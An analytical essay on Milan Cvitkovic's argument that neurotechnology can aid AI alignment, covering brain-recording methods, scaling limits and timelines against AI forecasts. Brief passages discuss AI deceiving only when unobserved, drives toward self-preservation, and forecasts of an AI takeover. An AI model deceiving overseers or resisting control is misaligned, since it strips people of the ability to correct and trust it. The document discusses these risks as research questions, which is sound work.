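# Milan Cvitkovic on neurotechnology for AI alignment: bottlenecks, timelines and funding priorities

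## What Cvitkovic wants neurotechnology to do for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Most alignment researchers study the AI, including how to train models, test them and read what goes on inside them. Milan Cvitkovic, who runs a company that makes brain implants, thinks the field should also study humans, with better instruments than now exist. Human values originate in human brains, so tools that measure brains might help get those values into machines. Hardly anyone funds such tools for that purpose, which he thinks is a mistake.

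Cvitkovic uses "neurotechnology" to mean any tool that directly observes or alters the state of a nervous system. This includes caffeine, antidepressants, MRI scanners and electrodes in the cortex, but not exercise or virtual-reality glasses, which act on the mind through the body's own pathways. Most of what he wants for alignment is neuroimaging, which measures the brain's structure or activity without altering it. Neurotechnology also includes brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which pass signals between a brain and a computer, for instance so that a paralysed person can move a cursor by intending to move a hand.

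Milan Cvitkovic is chief executive of Integral Neurotechnologies, which his Foresight Institute profile says he co-founded. Integral's *Pitch us a job*, a recruitment advertisement, describes him as a former AI researcher and software engineer, and as the first person hired at Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up teams to build scientific tools. Integral's first product is a miniature implant that records and modulates activity deep in the brains of severely ill patients. He therefore knows the engineering first-hand, but he also has a business interest when he says that neuroscience needs better instruments.

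He has made his case in three texts. The longest is a 2022 report, *Cause Area*, about what he calls differential neurotechnology development: building the most beneficial or risk-reducing neurotechnologies before the others. He entered a shorter version for a prize from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. In the same year he gave a talk in Lisbon, and Protocol Labs' *The Transformative Power of Neurotechnology* reproduces much of it. The third text is an essay, *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, which he linked on the discussion forum LessWrong, probably in 2023 or early 2024. (A commenter there discusses a proposal that Jan Leike published in 2023, and calls Leike OpenAI's head of alignment, a job Leike left in May 2024.)

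### Why look inside the brain at all

In the Lisbon talk, Cvitkovic starts from the observation that the brain makes our moral judgments, whatever one believes about the foundations of ethics. Introspection and language give some access to what it is doing. But people have used them for a few thousand years to try to turn their moral judgments into explicit rules, and he thinks none of the results looks especially suitable for aligning an AI. Other approaches therefore seem prudent to him.

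This is a fair reason to look for human values in the brain, but only a weak reason to expect to find them. People may have failed for so long to write these values down because language is poorly suited to the task. It could equally be that there is no clear set of values to describe, in which case brain scanning would face the same problem. Cvitkovic partly concedes this in *Cause Area*, where he says that "human values" may not be a well-defined concept, and that it may be impossible to derive them from any one person's brain.

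### The uses he names

His leading proposal is to record moral judgments as people form them. Many schemes for safe AI depend on human judgments of right and wrong, which developers usually collect through language or another conscious signal, such as a vote. Cvitkovic thinks neuroimaging could passively pick up intuitions and doubts that a person never expresses, all day long, while smart glasses record what the person is reacting to. In the talk he adds that judging a hypothetical case differs from judging a real situation, and that brain activity during hard moral deliberation holds more detail than thinking aloud can convey.

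Suppose a woman wearing camera glasses and some future portable brain scanner sees a man push past the queue in a pharmacy. She disapproves, then softens when she notices that he is carrying a child who is struggling to breathe. The glasses record the scene while the scanner records her brain activity. A program called a decoder turns the brain recording into an estimate of her judgment at each moment, say an 80 per cent chance of "that's wrong" at the start and 15 per cent at the end. An AI trains on this example and thousands of others until it can predict, from a new scene alone, how she would judge it. Developers could then use those predictions to score another AI's conduct, much as they now use people's ratings of a chatbot's answers.

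Someone has to teach the decoder which patterns of brain activity go with the judgment "wrong", and the obvious way is to scan a person while they say what they think of a few hundred scenes. If they misdescribe a reaction, the decoder learns the error. Cvitkovic hopes for better data as well as more of it. He wants to separate a judgment from motivated reasoning, and from the changes a memory undergoes each time a person recalls it. A working scanner would provide more data fairly directly, but to get better data, someone must first learn, without relying on what people report, what motivated reasoning looks like in the brain.

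The proposal is also in tension with his claim elsewhere in the talk that human instincts fit the modern world badly, and that most of our problems come from failing to behave as we already want to. If he is right, an accurate record of gut reactions would include some that people would rather not have. An AI trained on the woman's first half-second of reaction would learn to condemn the father in the pharmacy. Recording deliberation as well as reaction helps, but someone still has to decide which of the two to count, because a brain scan can't determine that.

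Cvitkovic also wants to measure wellbeing, which people remember and predict poorly. According to *Cause Area*, global health data suggest that people rate moderate depression as two to four times worse than living with a limp, but people who have had both depression and trouble moving about rate it as ten times worse. A direct measurement could correct errors of that size, and Cvitkovic suggests that it might form one component of the objective an AI optimises. He recognises the danger that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once something optimises hard for it (Goodhart's law). The easiest way to raise a brain-based happiness score may be to stimulate the brain's pleasure system directly, which people in the field call wireheading. Researchers would also have to work out what wellbeing is at the level of neurons before they could measure it there. The measure looks promising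 as a check on what people say about their lives, but making it a target for a powerful optimiser looks like one of the worse ideas on his list unless someone solves the Goodhart problem first.

Cvitkovic also suggests that engineers might build AI by copying parts of the brain, which he argues may be the closest thing we have to an optimiser aligned with human values. A perfect copy would be a whole-brain emulation, a simulation of one particular person's brain, and he says it would by definition be aligned with at least one human's values. That is true, but how reassuring it is depends largely on whose values they are. More usefully, he speculates that different circuits may control traits such as exploration and self-preservation, so an AI could be built to explore without a drive to preserve itself.

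An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, similarly argues that not everything about humans is safe, so researchers should copy only the behaviours and computations that help with AI safety. To do this, they would need to know why tiny alterations that fool an image classifier don't fool people, how the brain balances competing sources of reward, and how people simulate other minds well enough to cooperate with them. Neuroscientists have characterised all of this poorly, so they would have to identify the safe parts before anyone could copy them. Their findings might also help someone build a more powerful AI that is no safer, which Cvitkovic counts among the risks.

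He would also like to give an AI and a person the same difficult moral question, record the person's brain with advanced neuroimaging, and compare the two computations. An AI built along the lines of a brain would make the comparison easier. Researchers already work on interpretability, the study of what a model's internal calculations mean. Cvitkovic points out that this test needs "human interpretability" too, because the comparison depends on understanding how the person's neurons arrive at the verdict.

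Cvitkovic also suggests that, given enough data on one person, developers might train a model that reproduces that person's value judgments. Many such models could serve as a "moral parliament" that a more advanced AI consults, because real people would be too slow. For this to work, each model's errors must be smaller than the differences between people. Otherwise the members of the parliament would differ mostly because of noise. He also imagines that companies that control the hardware for advanced AI could sell it only to customers who pass a highly accurate lie detector test about what they intend to build. He admits that such measures may sound draconian.

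### Are instruments the bottleneck?

Most of these uses depend on knowledge that neuroscience doesn't yet have. In the talk Protocol Labs published, Cvitkovic says that neuroscience is "bottlenecked mainly by tools", so better neuroscience requires better neurotechnology. He expanded on this in the discussion under *Cause Area*, after a practitioner wrote that the highest impact would come from computational and algorithmic work rather than from devices that probe the brain. Cvitkovic replied that computational neuroscience will be useful eventually, but only as useful as the measurements it has to work with.

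There is decent evidence on the other side. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) recounts a 2016 experiment at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, in which a paralysed monkey walked again with a system that read activity from its cortex and stimulated the nerves that drive the leg. The essay credits machine learning that decoded the activity in real time, and explicitly rules out a better electrode array as the cause. Cvitkovic's own talk describes a similar case, in which researchers showed people pictures of faces, tracked blood oxygen in their brains with fMRI, and reconstructed the faces from the scans. They used an existing measurement method, and the advance came from the software, a deep generative model.

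These two cases count only partly against him, because both involve signals that existing devices could already record: an intention to move a leg, which shows up in a well-mapped part of the cortex, and the sight of a face. Better software can get more out of a recording, but it can't recover what the sensor never picked up. It isn't yet known whether present-day scanners pick up enough of a moral judgment. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by running the best current decoders on the best current recordings. Until someone does, "mainly" is a guess, though better instruments would almost certainly help.

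### Two replies from the comment thread

Under the link to *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, two readers pushed back on the essay.

One reader had been arguing since about 2010 that neuroscience should supply the content of coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The reader says that alignment researchers have since mostly hoped to delegate this work. Some would upload wise people as emulations and let them work it out at high speed, while others would let a superintelligent AI infer the structure of the human mind for itself. The reader welcomes Cvitkovic's interest because, in their view, almost nobody has tried to extract the human decision procedure by ordinary research on brains and behaviour. But they argue that the essential ingredient is neuroscience, not just neurotechnology, because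 the work needs theories and insights as well as data. They think people should search mainstream neuroscience for those theories and insights.

Someone replied "Agree!", probably Cvitkovic, who had said he was posting the link to get feedback, though the attribution is uncertain. If he wrote it, he conceded a good deal. Scanners alone can't make up for a field's lack of theory, and a funder who accepts the correction should put some money into people who can say what to look for. Tools are still needed to test theories, some of which require measurements that no current device can make.

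The other reader discussed the part of the essay that the thread labels "Proposition 1 Reason 2". As the reader restates it, anyone who wants to know whether a model performs some human mental operation must first define the operation, and the best way to check the definition is to test it in humans. The reader is sympathetic, but doubts that alignment needs this. For example, deception can be defined as systematically causing false beliefs to serve some end other than truth, which assumes nothing about what the model believes or intends. Researchers can then look for whatever inside the model produces the behaviour, and change it.

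In the reader's example, a language model answers a question correctly in one context and falsely in another. It may be lying as a person does, by asserting what it believes to be untrue, or the context may have led it to play a character who tends to give the wrong answer, with no belief or intention involved. Both do harm, but a definition of lying that scientists had validated in human brains would cover only the first case. A definition based on behaviour would cover both.

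This is a good objection, and it seems right for misconduct that people can recognise, but less secure for misconduct they can't. Researchers need examples of a behaviour to trace its causes inside a model, and a system that deceives only when nobody can check will supply few. A tested account of what deception consists of in humans might give them something to search for in advance. It might also mislead them if models deceive by means that have no human counterpart, a possibility the reader also raises.

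The objection also applies to only one part of Cvitkovic's programme, the comparison of an AI's computations with a person's. It doesn't affect his proposals to record moral judgments and measure wellbeing, because even a perfectly honest AI would need to find out what people value. The reader was unsure how convincing the objection was, and ended by asking Cvitkovic why he expects human concepts to be essential. No answer from him is known. His 2022 texts don't answer the question either, since they treat the comparison as worth trying and never argue that alignment is impossible without it.

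### One part of a portfolio

In the 2022 texts, Cvitkovic claims less for neurotechnology than the essay's title suggests. In Lisbon he called it "not a silver bullet by any means" and one part of a broader portfolio of safety work. He said none of these uses was likely to matter within five years (*Cause Area* suggests 10 to 20 years with a concerted effort), and that nobody should cut back on language-model safety, interpretability or governance to make room for them.

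Cvitkovic argues that neurotechnology and AI safety mostly don't compete for people, because neurotechnology draws on neurobiologists and on biomedical and medical-device engineers, few of whom would otherwise be working on AI safety. That seems right about staff, but the argument doesn't cover money. A donor with a fixed budget for AI safety who pays for a brain scanner has less for everything else. To persuade that donor, Cvitkovic has to show that the scanner is a better purchase than the alternatives, which is much harder than showing that it belongs on a list of things worth funding.

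## Which brain-recording methods matter and how far they fall short

Every existing brain-recording method lacks something that Cvitkovic's proposals need, so a donor comparing a brain scanner with other safety work has to ask which scanner. Much of the difference between methods is in their spatial resolution, the smallest distance between events that a method can tell apart, and their temporal resolution, the shortest time between events that it can tell apart. The table uses the 2022 figures from *Cause Area*, except for the fMRI row. *Cause Area* gives no fMRI figures, so those come from *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the write-up of a meeting of 16 researchers and specialists.

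| Method | What it measures | Spatial resolution | Temporal resolution | Coverage | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Outer brain | No |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Mostly outer brain | No |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | About 1 mm | About 1 second | Whole brain | No |
| Electrode arrays in the cortex | Voltage beside neurons | Single neurons or small groups | Tens of microseconds | A small patch | Yes, through the skull |
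| Endovascular electrodes | Voltage, from inside a blood vessel | No figure | No figure | Cortex beside the vessel | Yes, by catheter |
| Functional ultrasound | Blood volume | Millimetres | Milliseconds | The region under the probe | Usually a gap or window in the skull |

Cvitkovic doesn't want donors to pay for most of this list. The practitioner who favoured computational work over brain-probing devices also wrote that EEG, fMRI and existing ways of stimulating the brain had little bearing on existential risk. Cvitkovic agreed that they were probably not priorities, except as aids to other tools, such as using an MRI scan to help aim an ultrasound beam. He said he had listed them only for completeness. He is betting on far better methods, and the one he names is ultrasound imaging. He writes that prototypes improve on fMRI tenfold in spatial resolution, temporal resolution and sensitivity.

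This ranking seems to underrate fMRI slightly. According to the workshop write-up, fMRI has been used to reconstruct vision and language, and the reconstructed faces in Cvitkovic's own talk also came from fMRI. But his leading proposal needs a device that people can wear or have implanted all day, which rules out MRI scanners.

### Is ultrasound ten times better than fMRI?

A functional ultrasound probe sends rapid pulses of sound into the brain and records the echoes. Software can filter out the echoes from still tissue, which are the same each time, and keep the changing echoes from moving blood. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels widen and hold more blood.

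The workshop write-up gives ultrasound's diffraction limit as 0.1 mm, ten times finer than fMRI's 1 mm, but *Cause Area* lists functional ultrasound at a millimetre, no better than fMRI. Both figures can be right, because resolution depends on whether the sound has to pass through the skull. The finest detail a sound wave can show is roughly one wavelength. Sound travels through the brain at about 1,540 metres a second, so at 15 MHz (15 million cycles a second) its wavelength is 0.1 mm. An adult skull blocks most sound at that frequency. Doctors who measure blood flow through intact bone use about 2 MHz, where the wavelength is nearly 0.8 mm and most of the advantage over fMRI is lost. Super-resolution techniques can beat the diffraction limit, but they are still limited by how much signal gets through the skull.

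That factor of ten matters a great deal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers identified about 16,000 cells in one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that density, a cube 0.1 mm wide would hold about 16.

The claim about time is weaker. An ultrasound probe can take an image every few milliseconds, but it images blood, which responds slowly. Cvitkovic says in his talk that the changes in blood oxygen behind fMRI take half a second to a second, and blood volume is part of the same slow response. Taking images faster tracks that response more smoothly and helps average out noise, but it doesn't reveal when the neurons fired. If the woman in the pharmacy disapproved and relented within half a second, ultrasound would probably blur the two reactions together, much as fMRI would.

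Cvitkovic doesn't define sensitivity, but bone reduces it under any definition. *Automatic Aberration Correction for Transcranial Functional and Super-Resolution Ultrasound Imaging* (2026) describes a test on three mice, whose skulls are far thinner than ours. The experimenters stimulated the animals' whiskers while imaging through the skull at 15 MHz. They could see the cortex respond, but activity in the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, appeared only after software corrected for the skull's distortion. Most functional ultrasound studies avoid the problem by opening or thinning the skull.

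Human studies have mostly done the same, or chosen people whose skulls don't block much ultrasound. *UltraDfeGAN* (2025), a paper on generating synthetic ultrasound images, cites work on newborns, on patients during brain surgery, and on people with an acoustically transparent window or implant in the skull. *Helmet ultrasound for brain imaging in post-hemicraniectomy patients* (2025) covers people who were already missing a large piece of skull after surgery. Ultrasound has therefore clearly beaten fMRI only when little or no bone was in the way. Cvitkovic also told his Lisbon audience that people might one day wear an ultrasound imager. He may be right, but a wearable version would lose much of the tenfold advantage unless researchers found a way to recover it.

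The most encouraging recent result for a wearable comes from a related method, photoacoustic imaging. It sends in light, which blood absorbs. The blood warms, expands slightly and gives off ultrasound, so the sound has to cross the skull only once, on the way out. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used it on people with intact skulls (*Photoacoustic imaging of human brain function through intact adult skulls*). *Cause Area* puts the method's resolution at a millimetre and a few hundred milliseconds, which would make it roughly a match for fMRI, without the magnet. That would be much more convenient, but photoacoustic imaging also measures blood, so it has the same lag as fMRI.

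### The complaint that the field is stuck

The most pessimistic comment on *Cause Area* came from someone who had started a career in BCIs almost fifteen years earlier and left for venture capital and private equity after realising how stuck the field was. They had hoped Cvitkovic's report would describe a breakthrough, but they judged the field to be at "a complete stand still", at least for devices that healthy people might use.

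They blamed two barriers. The first is the layers around the brain, which act as a low-pass filter. These layers let slow, broad changes in voltage through but smear out fast, local ones, so electrodes on the scalp can't pick out small groups of neurons. Electrodes under the skull avoid this, but hardly anyone would have surgery without a medical need. The second is the scar tissue that electrodes inside the brain provoke. The device then has to use stronger signals to get through the scar, which causes more scarring. Immunosuppressant drugs can prevent this, but a healthy person is unlikely to accept them.

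Cvitkovic replied that minimally invasive ultrasound, endovascular BCIs and optogenetic cell therapy "all get around" these barriers, and that none had existed fifteen years earlier. He also regretted listing electrodes in the cortex first, since readers would take them for the state of the art.

Cvitkovic was right about ultrasound in principle. A probe under a window in the skull avoids most of the bone and doesn't touch the tissue that scars. But it still requires surgery, so it addresses his engineering objection better than his objection about healthy users.

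Surgeons can deliver endovascular electrodes to the brain through a vein, using a catheter, without opening the skull. In his 2022 talk, Cvitkovic said five patients had the implant made by Synchron, the company furthest along, and that some had reportedly used it to send texts and manage their money. Synchron reported in 2024 that six patients in its American trial had gone a year without death or lasting disability from the device. This looks like a good way to let a paralysed person click a mouse. It is much less promising for studying values, because the implant has only 16 electrodes, which pick up the blended activity of many neurons through the vessel wall, and surgeons can place it only where there is a suitable vein.

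Optogenetic cell therapy has produced the fewest results so far. Researchers would graft in neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein, let them grow connections with the patient's own neurons, and use light to communicate with the graft. *Cause Area* classed optogenetics as preclinical, and nobody appears to have published a recording from a human brain made with such a graft. The light-sensitive protein lets engineers control neurons, but to read from them, which most of the alignment proposals require, they need another component that signals when a neuron fires.

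The electrodes that Cvitkovic regretted listing first have done best. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a patient who used an implant independently every day for two years and went back to full-time work. ALS destroys the nerves that control the muscles. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first trial participant, a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease, had used its implant to speak in real time. She chose her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. The device sits entirely inside the body, and Paradromics says it records individual neurons.

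Neuralink began human trials in 2024 with an implant that has 1,024 electrodes. Within weeks, some of the threads carrying the electrodes had pulled back out of the first patient's brain. The German company Cortec places its electrodes on the surface of the cortex. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that one Cortec patient, who received the device to aid recovery from a stroke, learned to control a computer with it. She says the most advanced companies are moving from early feasibility studies to the pivotal trials that regulators require.

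Two years of daily speech is hard to reconcile with the view that scarring soon ruins an implant, though the signal may not have held up, because a decoder that keeps relearning can hide a slow decline. Paradromics reported more direct evidence in October 2026, when it said its electrodes had recorded stable signals for over four years, but this was in two sheep and the company has an interest in the result. The former researcher seems to have been too pessimistic about scar tissue but so far right about healthy users, since the people in these trials are seriously ill or disabled.

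Cvitkovic accepts that non-medical BCIs will spread slowly, but says they can still matter for AI safety. That's a fair answer for some of his proposals. For example, a laboratory could compare an AI's computations with those of a handful of volunteers. The answer is weaker for a moral parliament, because a dozen paralysed patients wouldn't represent the wider population.

### Counting neurons

Even an electrode that lasts for decades records only the activity next to it. Sumner Norman, who co-authored the study that imaged human brain activity through a transparent skull window, argued in a comment that electrodes will never scale to the whole brain. He works on the rival technology, but his calculation doesn't depend on that. The established Utah array recorded hundreds of separate signals, or channels, at once, and the newest implants recorded thousands. Norman generously assumed 10,000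 channels, with one neuron per channel.

He then applied a trend from a 2011 paper by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording, who surveyed 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, going from 10,000 neurons to N takes 7.4 × log₂(N / 10,000) years. A mouse brain has about 10⁸ neurons, which takes 13.3 doublings, or 98 years. A human brain has about 10¹¹, which takes 23.3 doublings, or 172 years. Counting from 2023, Norman's premises therefore give dates of about 2121 and 2195, not the 2030 and 2104 in his comment.

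Stevenson and Kording expected recordings of about 1,000 neurons within some 15 years, and *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) finds that hundreds to thousands are now routine. *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, the website where Stevenson logs new results, still gives a doubling time of about seven years. Others think growth has sped up. *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted the same kind of data with a method that gives more weight to the largest recordings, and got 4.5 years. A second model, which lets the growth rate rise, gave 3.6 years. Stevenson then reran the analysis and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions.

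If the number of recorded neurons doubles every 4.5 years, Norman's estimate for recording a whole human brain falls from 172 years to 105. At 3.6 years per doubling, it falls to 84. All of these are too long to help with AI alignment. Norman also assumed too high a starting point for human implants, and starting from 1,000 neurons adds 25 years at the original rate.

Microscopes have done far better than electrodes, with the number of neurons recorded at once doubling in a little under two years by the 2021 estimate. In mice, researchers have imaged about a million neurons at once. If that number doubled every two years, it would cover the whole mouse brain in 13 years. But these experiments depend on fluorescent indicators inside the neurons and often on replacing part of the skull with a glass window, and the million-neuron recording captured only two frames a second, too slow to catch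 individual firings. Light also scatters in tissue, which limits how deep researchers can image. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain faces severe physical constraints and will probably remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future. No one has yet recorded 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once, even a worm.

Electrodes also kill cells as they are inserted. The neuroscientist Markus Meister's "butcher number" is the number of neurons a device destroys for each one it records. Norman puts it at about 200 for the Utah array and 2.5 for Neuropixels, a much thinner probe that surgeons have used in a few people. Even at 2.5, a device could record at most 29 per cent of the brain's neurons, because it would destroy the rest in the process. Norman concludes that whole-brain recording needs a butcher number of zero, and he doubts that electrodes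 can reach it while picking out single neurons.

A high butcher number is much less alarming at small scale. Recording 1,000 neurons with a butcher number of 200 destroys 200,000 neurons, or about 0.0002 per cent of the brain. A patient who can't speak may well think that loss worthwhile, but a healthy volunteer in a study of moral judgment has less reason to.

### How much of the brain does alignment need?

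Whole-brain emulation is the only one of Cvitkovic's proposals that clearly needs data on nearly every neuron, and even there Zanichelli and colleagues hope to infer much of the activity from maps of the brain's wiring. According to the workshop write-up, most neurotechnological approaches to alignment need measurements from people who are awake and doing things, and coarse methods that cover the whole brain are the easiest way to get them.

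Recording more neurons also brings diminishing returns. When Stevenson and Kording tested how well they could predict one neuron's firing from the other recorded neurons, accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of neurons. If that pattern holds, going from 1,000 neurons to 10,000 improves accuracy no more than going from 100 to 1,000. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), Urai, Doiron and colleagues review an experiment in which a single summary signal from the visual cortex predicted an animal's choices almost as well as the full recording did. They doubt that every question about the brain requires recording all of it.

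Where to record may matter more than how many neurons to record. Speech implants work partly because surgeons know which areas of cortex control the mouth and tongue. Nobody has found an equivalent area for moral judgment, and there may not be one. Another experiment that Urai and colleagues review recorded about 30,000 neurons in mice making simple visual judgments. The neurons that reflected the animal's choice were sparse and widely scattered, and many lay in deep regions that earlier research on decisions had overlooked. If the neurons involved in human moral judgment are similarly scattered, an electrode array would miss most of their activity, and so might an ultrasound probe under a small window.

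This counts somewhat against Cvitkovic's ranking. A team that doesn't know which part of the brain to record should first scan the whole brain, even coarsely. fMRI is the only method in the table that can do this in a healthy person, and it could show the team where to cut the window.

Urai and colleagues report that much of the activity across a mouse's brain tracks its movements, including fidgets unrelated to the task, even in well-trained animals concentrating on their work. Facial movements have a strong effect. Even with better resolution, a decoder that seems to detect the woman's disapproval in the pharmacy might really be detecting her frown, and a camera pointed at her face could do that for much less money.

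## Whether the tools could be ready before transformative AI

Even if a team knew which part of the brain to record and could afford the best instrument, the instrument would have to be ready before transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In 2022, Cvitkovic expected neurotechnologies then in clinical trials to have large-scale effects on society in one to five decades, with a mean of 30 years, or about 2052. He also thought that a concerted effort could make some neurotechnologies useful for AI safety in 10 to 20 years, or 2032 to 2042. The second estimate is the one that matters for alignment, but he derives both from the same history.

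### Where the 30 years come from

In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic started from a rule of thumb that inventions take about 20 years to go from first demonstration to adoption. He reviewed a dozen past cases and concluded that 20 years was too short. Deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease with pulses from implanted electrodes, took about 40 years by his count, and cochlear implants took about 50.

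He used a different endpoint for each technology. He counted until hundreds of thousands of people had cochlear implants, until most American households had a mobile phone, and until regulators approved magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil outside the head to treat depression. The table below compares the medical devices by the time from first use in people to first approval by the FDA, the American regulator.

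| Device | First use in people | First FDA approval | Years between | Cvitkovic's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep brain stimulation | Late 1960s | 1997 | About 30 | About 40 years to consistent use |
| Cochlear implant | 1957 | 1984 | 27 | About 50 years to consistent use |
| Magnetic stimulation | 1985 | 2008 | 23 | 9 years to human use, about 12 more to approval |
| Electrode arrays in the cortex | 2004 | None yet | 22 so far | No approval in 18 years (as of 2022) |
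| Stentrode (Synchron's endovascular implant) | 2019 | None yet | 7 so far | 6 years to sheep, 6 more to humans |

The three finished cases average about 27 years, so Cvitkovic's figure of 30 years is fairly accurate under a stricter definition, especially since wide use comes after approval.

Some of his dates are wrong. He dates the Stentrode's first patient to 2022, but in his talk that year, which Protocol Labs published, he said four Australians had already had one for over a year. Surgeons in Melbourne implanted the first in 2019, three years after the published sheep study rather than six. He counts about 12 years from the first reports that repeated magnetic pulses helped depression to the treatment's approval, but the reports came in 1994 and approval in 2008, 14 years later. He also blames a 20-year pause in deep brain stimulation on the founding of the FDA in 1976. The FDA is decades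 older, and 1976 is when Congress gave it broad authority over medical devices. His starting dates are debatable too. Many histories of deep brain stimulation begin in 1987, when a team in Grenoble developed the modern form of the treatment, and approval came only ten years later.

The list also overrepresents inventions that succeeded. Second Sight sold an approved retinal implant and then went out of business. Cyberkinetics tried for five years to commercialise an electrode array for the cortex, and couldn't raise more money after 2009. Cvitkovic mentions both companies, but he can't include their devices in an average of how long inventions took to succeed, so his estimate is probably too short for a typical implant.

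Cvitkovic's timeline may be too long for scanners. His list has no imaging methods, although imaging is what he most wants for alignment. Doctors in London made the first CT scan of a patient's brain in 1971, and hospitals in many countries had scanners by 1980. That contradicts his claim that wide adoption within ten years of first human use would be unprecedented for a neurotechnology. Researchers first tracked human brain activity with fMRI in the early 1990s, and about ten years later it was a standard tool in psychology. Machines that need no surgery seem to spread much faster than implants.

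### A few volunteers might be enough

Cvitkovic makes a good point that a laboratory with a handful of volunteers doesn't have to wait for mass adoption, so the tools could be useful in less than 30 years. He also imagines an AI learning to imitate one person's values shortly before AI starts to improve very quickly. Small differences at that stage could have large effects later, so better access to that person's moral judgments might change the outcome.

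Cvitkovic shortens the timeline from 30 years because he says a laboratory may need only a successful demonstration in people. Neurotechnologies, he says, tend to take 10 to 20 years to get there from preclinical work. His own examples are, if anything, faster. Electrode arrays took about ten years to go from the first animal studies to a patient, and the Stentrode took three years from the published sheep study.

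A first demonstration in people is the wrong milestone, because functional ultrasound, Cvitkovic's leading candidate, had already passed it by 2022 and still doesn't give a sharp picture through an intact adult skull. His list doesn't show how long such problems take to solve. Even a good scanner doesn't yield results straight away. More than two decades passed between the first fMRI studies and the reconstructed faces in his talk. A team would also have to train a decoder on its volunteers, show that the decoder works in new situations, and persuade an AI company to use it.

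So 2032 to 2042 is a reasonable guess with little to support it. It also assumes a concerted effort, and each year without one pushes the dates back. By his figures, an effort that began in 2027 would deliver something useful between 2037 and 2047.

### How soon AI might get there

Cvitkovic didn't expect neurotechnology to matter for AI safety in the five years ending in 2027. Some forecasters now expect AI research to become largely automated that year.

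METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks that mostly involve software, compared with about one hour in March 2025. It estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. If that continued, a model could do a ten-year project (about 20,000 working hours) by late 2029.

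The same month, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined OpenAI's board. By a takeover he means that AI systems would be in control, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

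Forecasters at the AI Futures Project also now expect earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of these forecasters gave even odds of reaching this point before 2029.

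They changed their minds largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

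Task horizons may also fail to measure what matters. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment in METR's update. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares projections from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real ones and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than projected.

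At 3.6 months per doubling, a 41-fold gap adds a delay of only 19 months. The ten-year project would move from late 2029 to 2031, still just before Cvitkovic's window opens. A slower growth rate matters more. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR found for 2019 to 2025, the same project would move to about 2035, well inside the window. This calculation is rough because the ten-year threshold is arbitrary and Naam's ratios are for a different success rate. Still, it suggests that Cvitkovic needs AI progress to slow down, and that correcting for exaggerated benchmarks would not give him enough time by itself.

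Some forecasts are much longer. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Cvitkovic's whole window would fall before that date. But the survey is three years old and predates most of the progress that METR measured, so it deserves much less weight than the recent evidence. Transformative AI will probably arrive before the tools Cvitkovic wants, but there is a fair chance that it won't.

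### Whether AI could speed up the tools

Neurotechnology might keep up with AI if AI makes all research faster. *Superintelligence Superintimate* says AI has contributed to a growing share of the field's advances since 2016. In the 2023 LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade*, the author guessed that people would need about 15 years to upgrade their minds with brain-computer interfaces, but would lose control of AI in about six. The author hoped AI could help close the gap by assisting with the science, and listed this first among ways to do so.

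How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work is design and analysis. Suppose a 15-year programme spends five years on design and analysis, and ten on manufacturing, surgery, recovery and trials. If AI makes the design and analysis ten times faster, the programme still takes 10.5 years. If the proportions are reversed, it takes six. An implant is probably closer to the first case. Synchron's American trial had to follow its patients for a year, which AI could not have shortened. A scanner that works from outside the head is closer to the second, because volunteers can try a new version without an operation.

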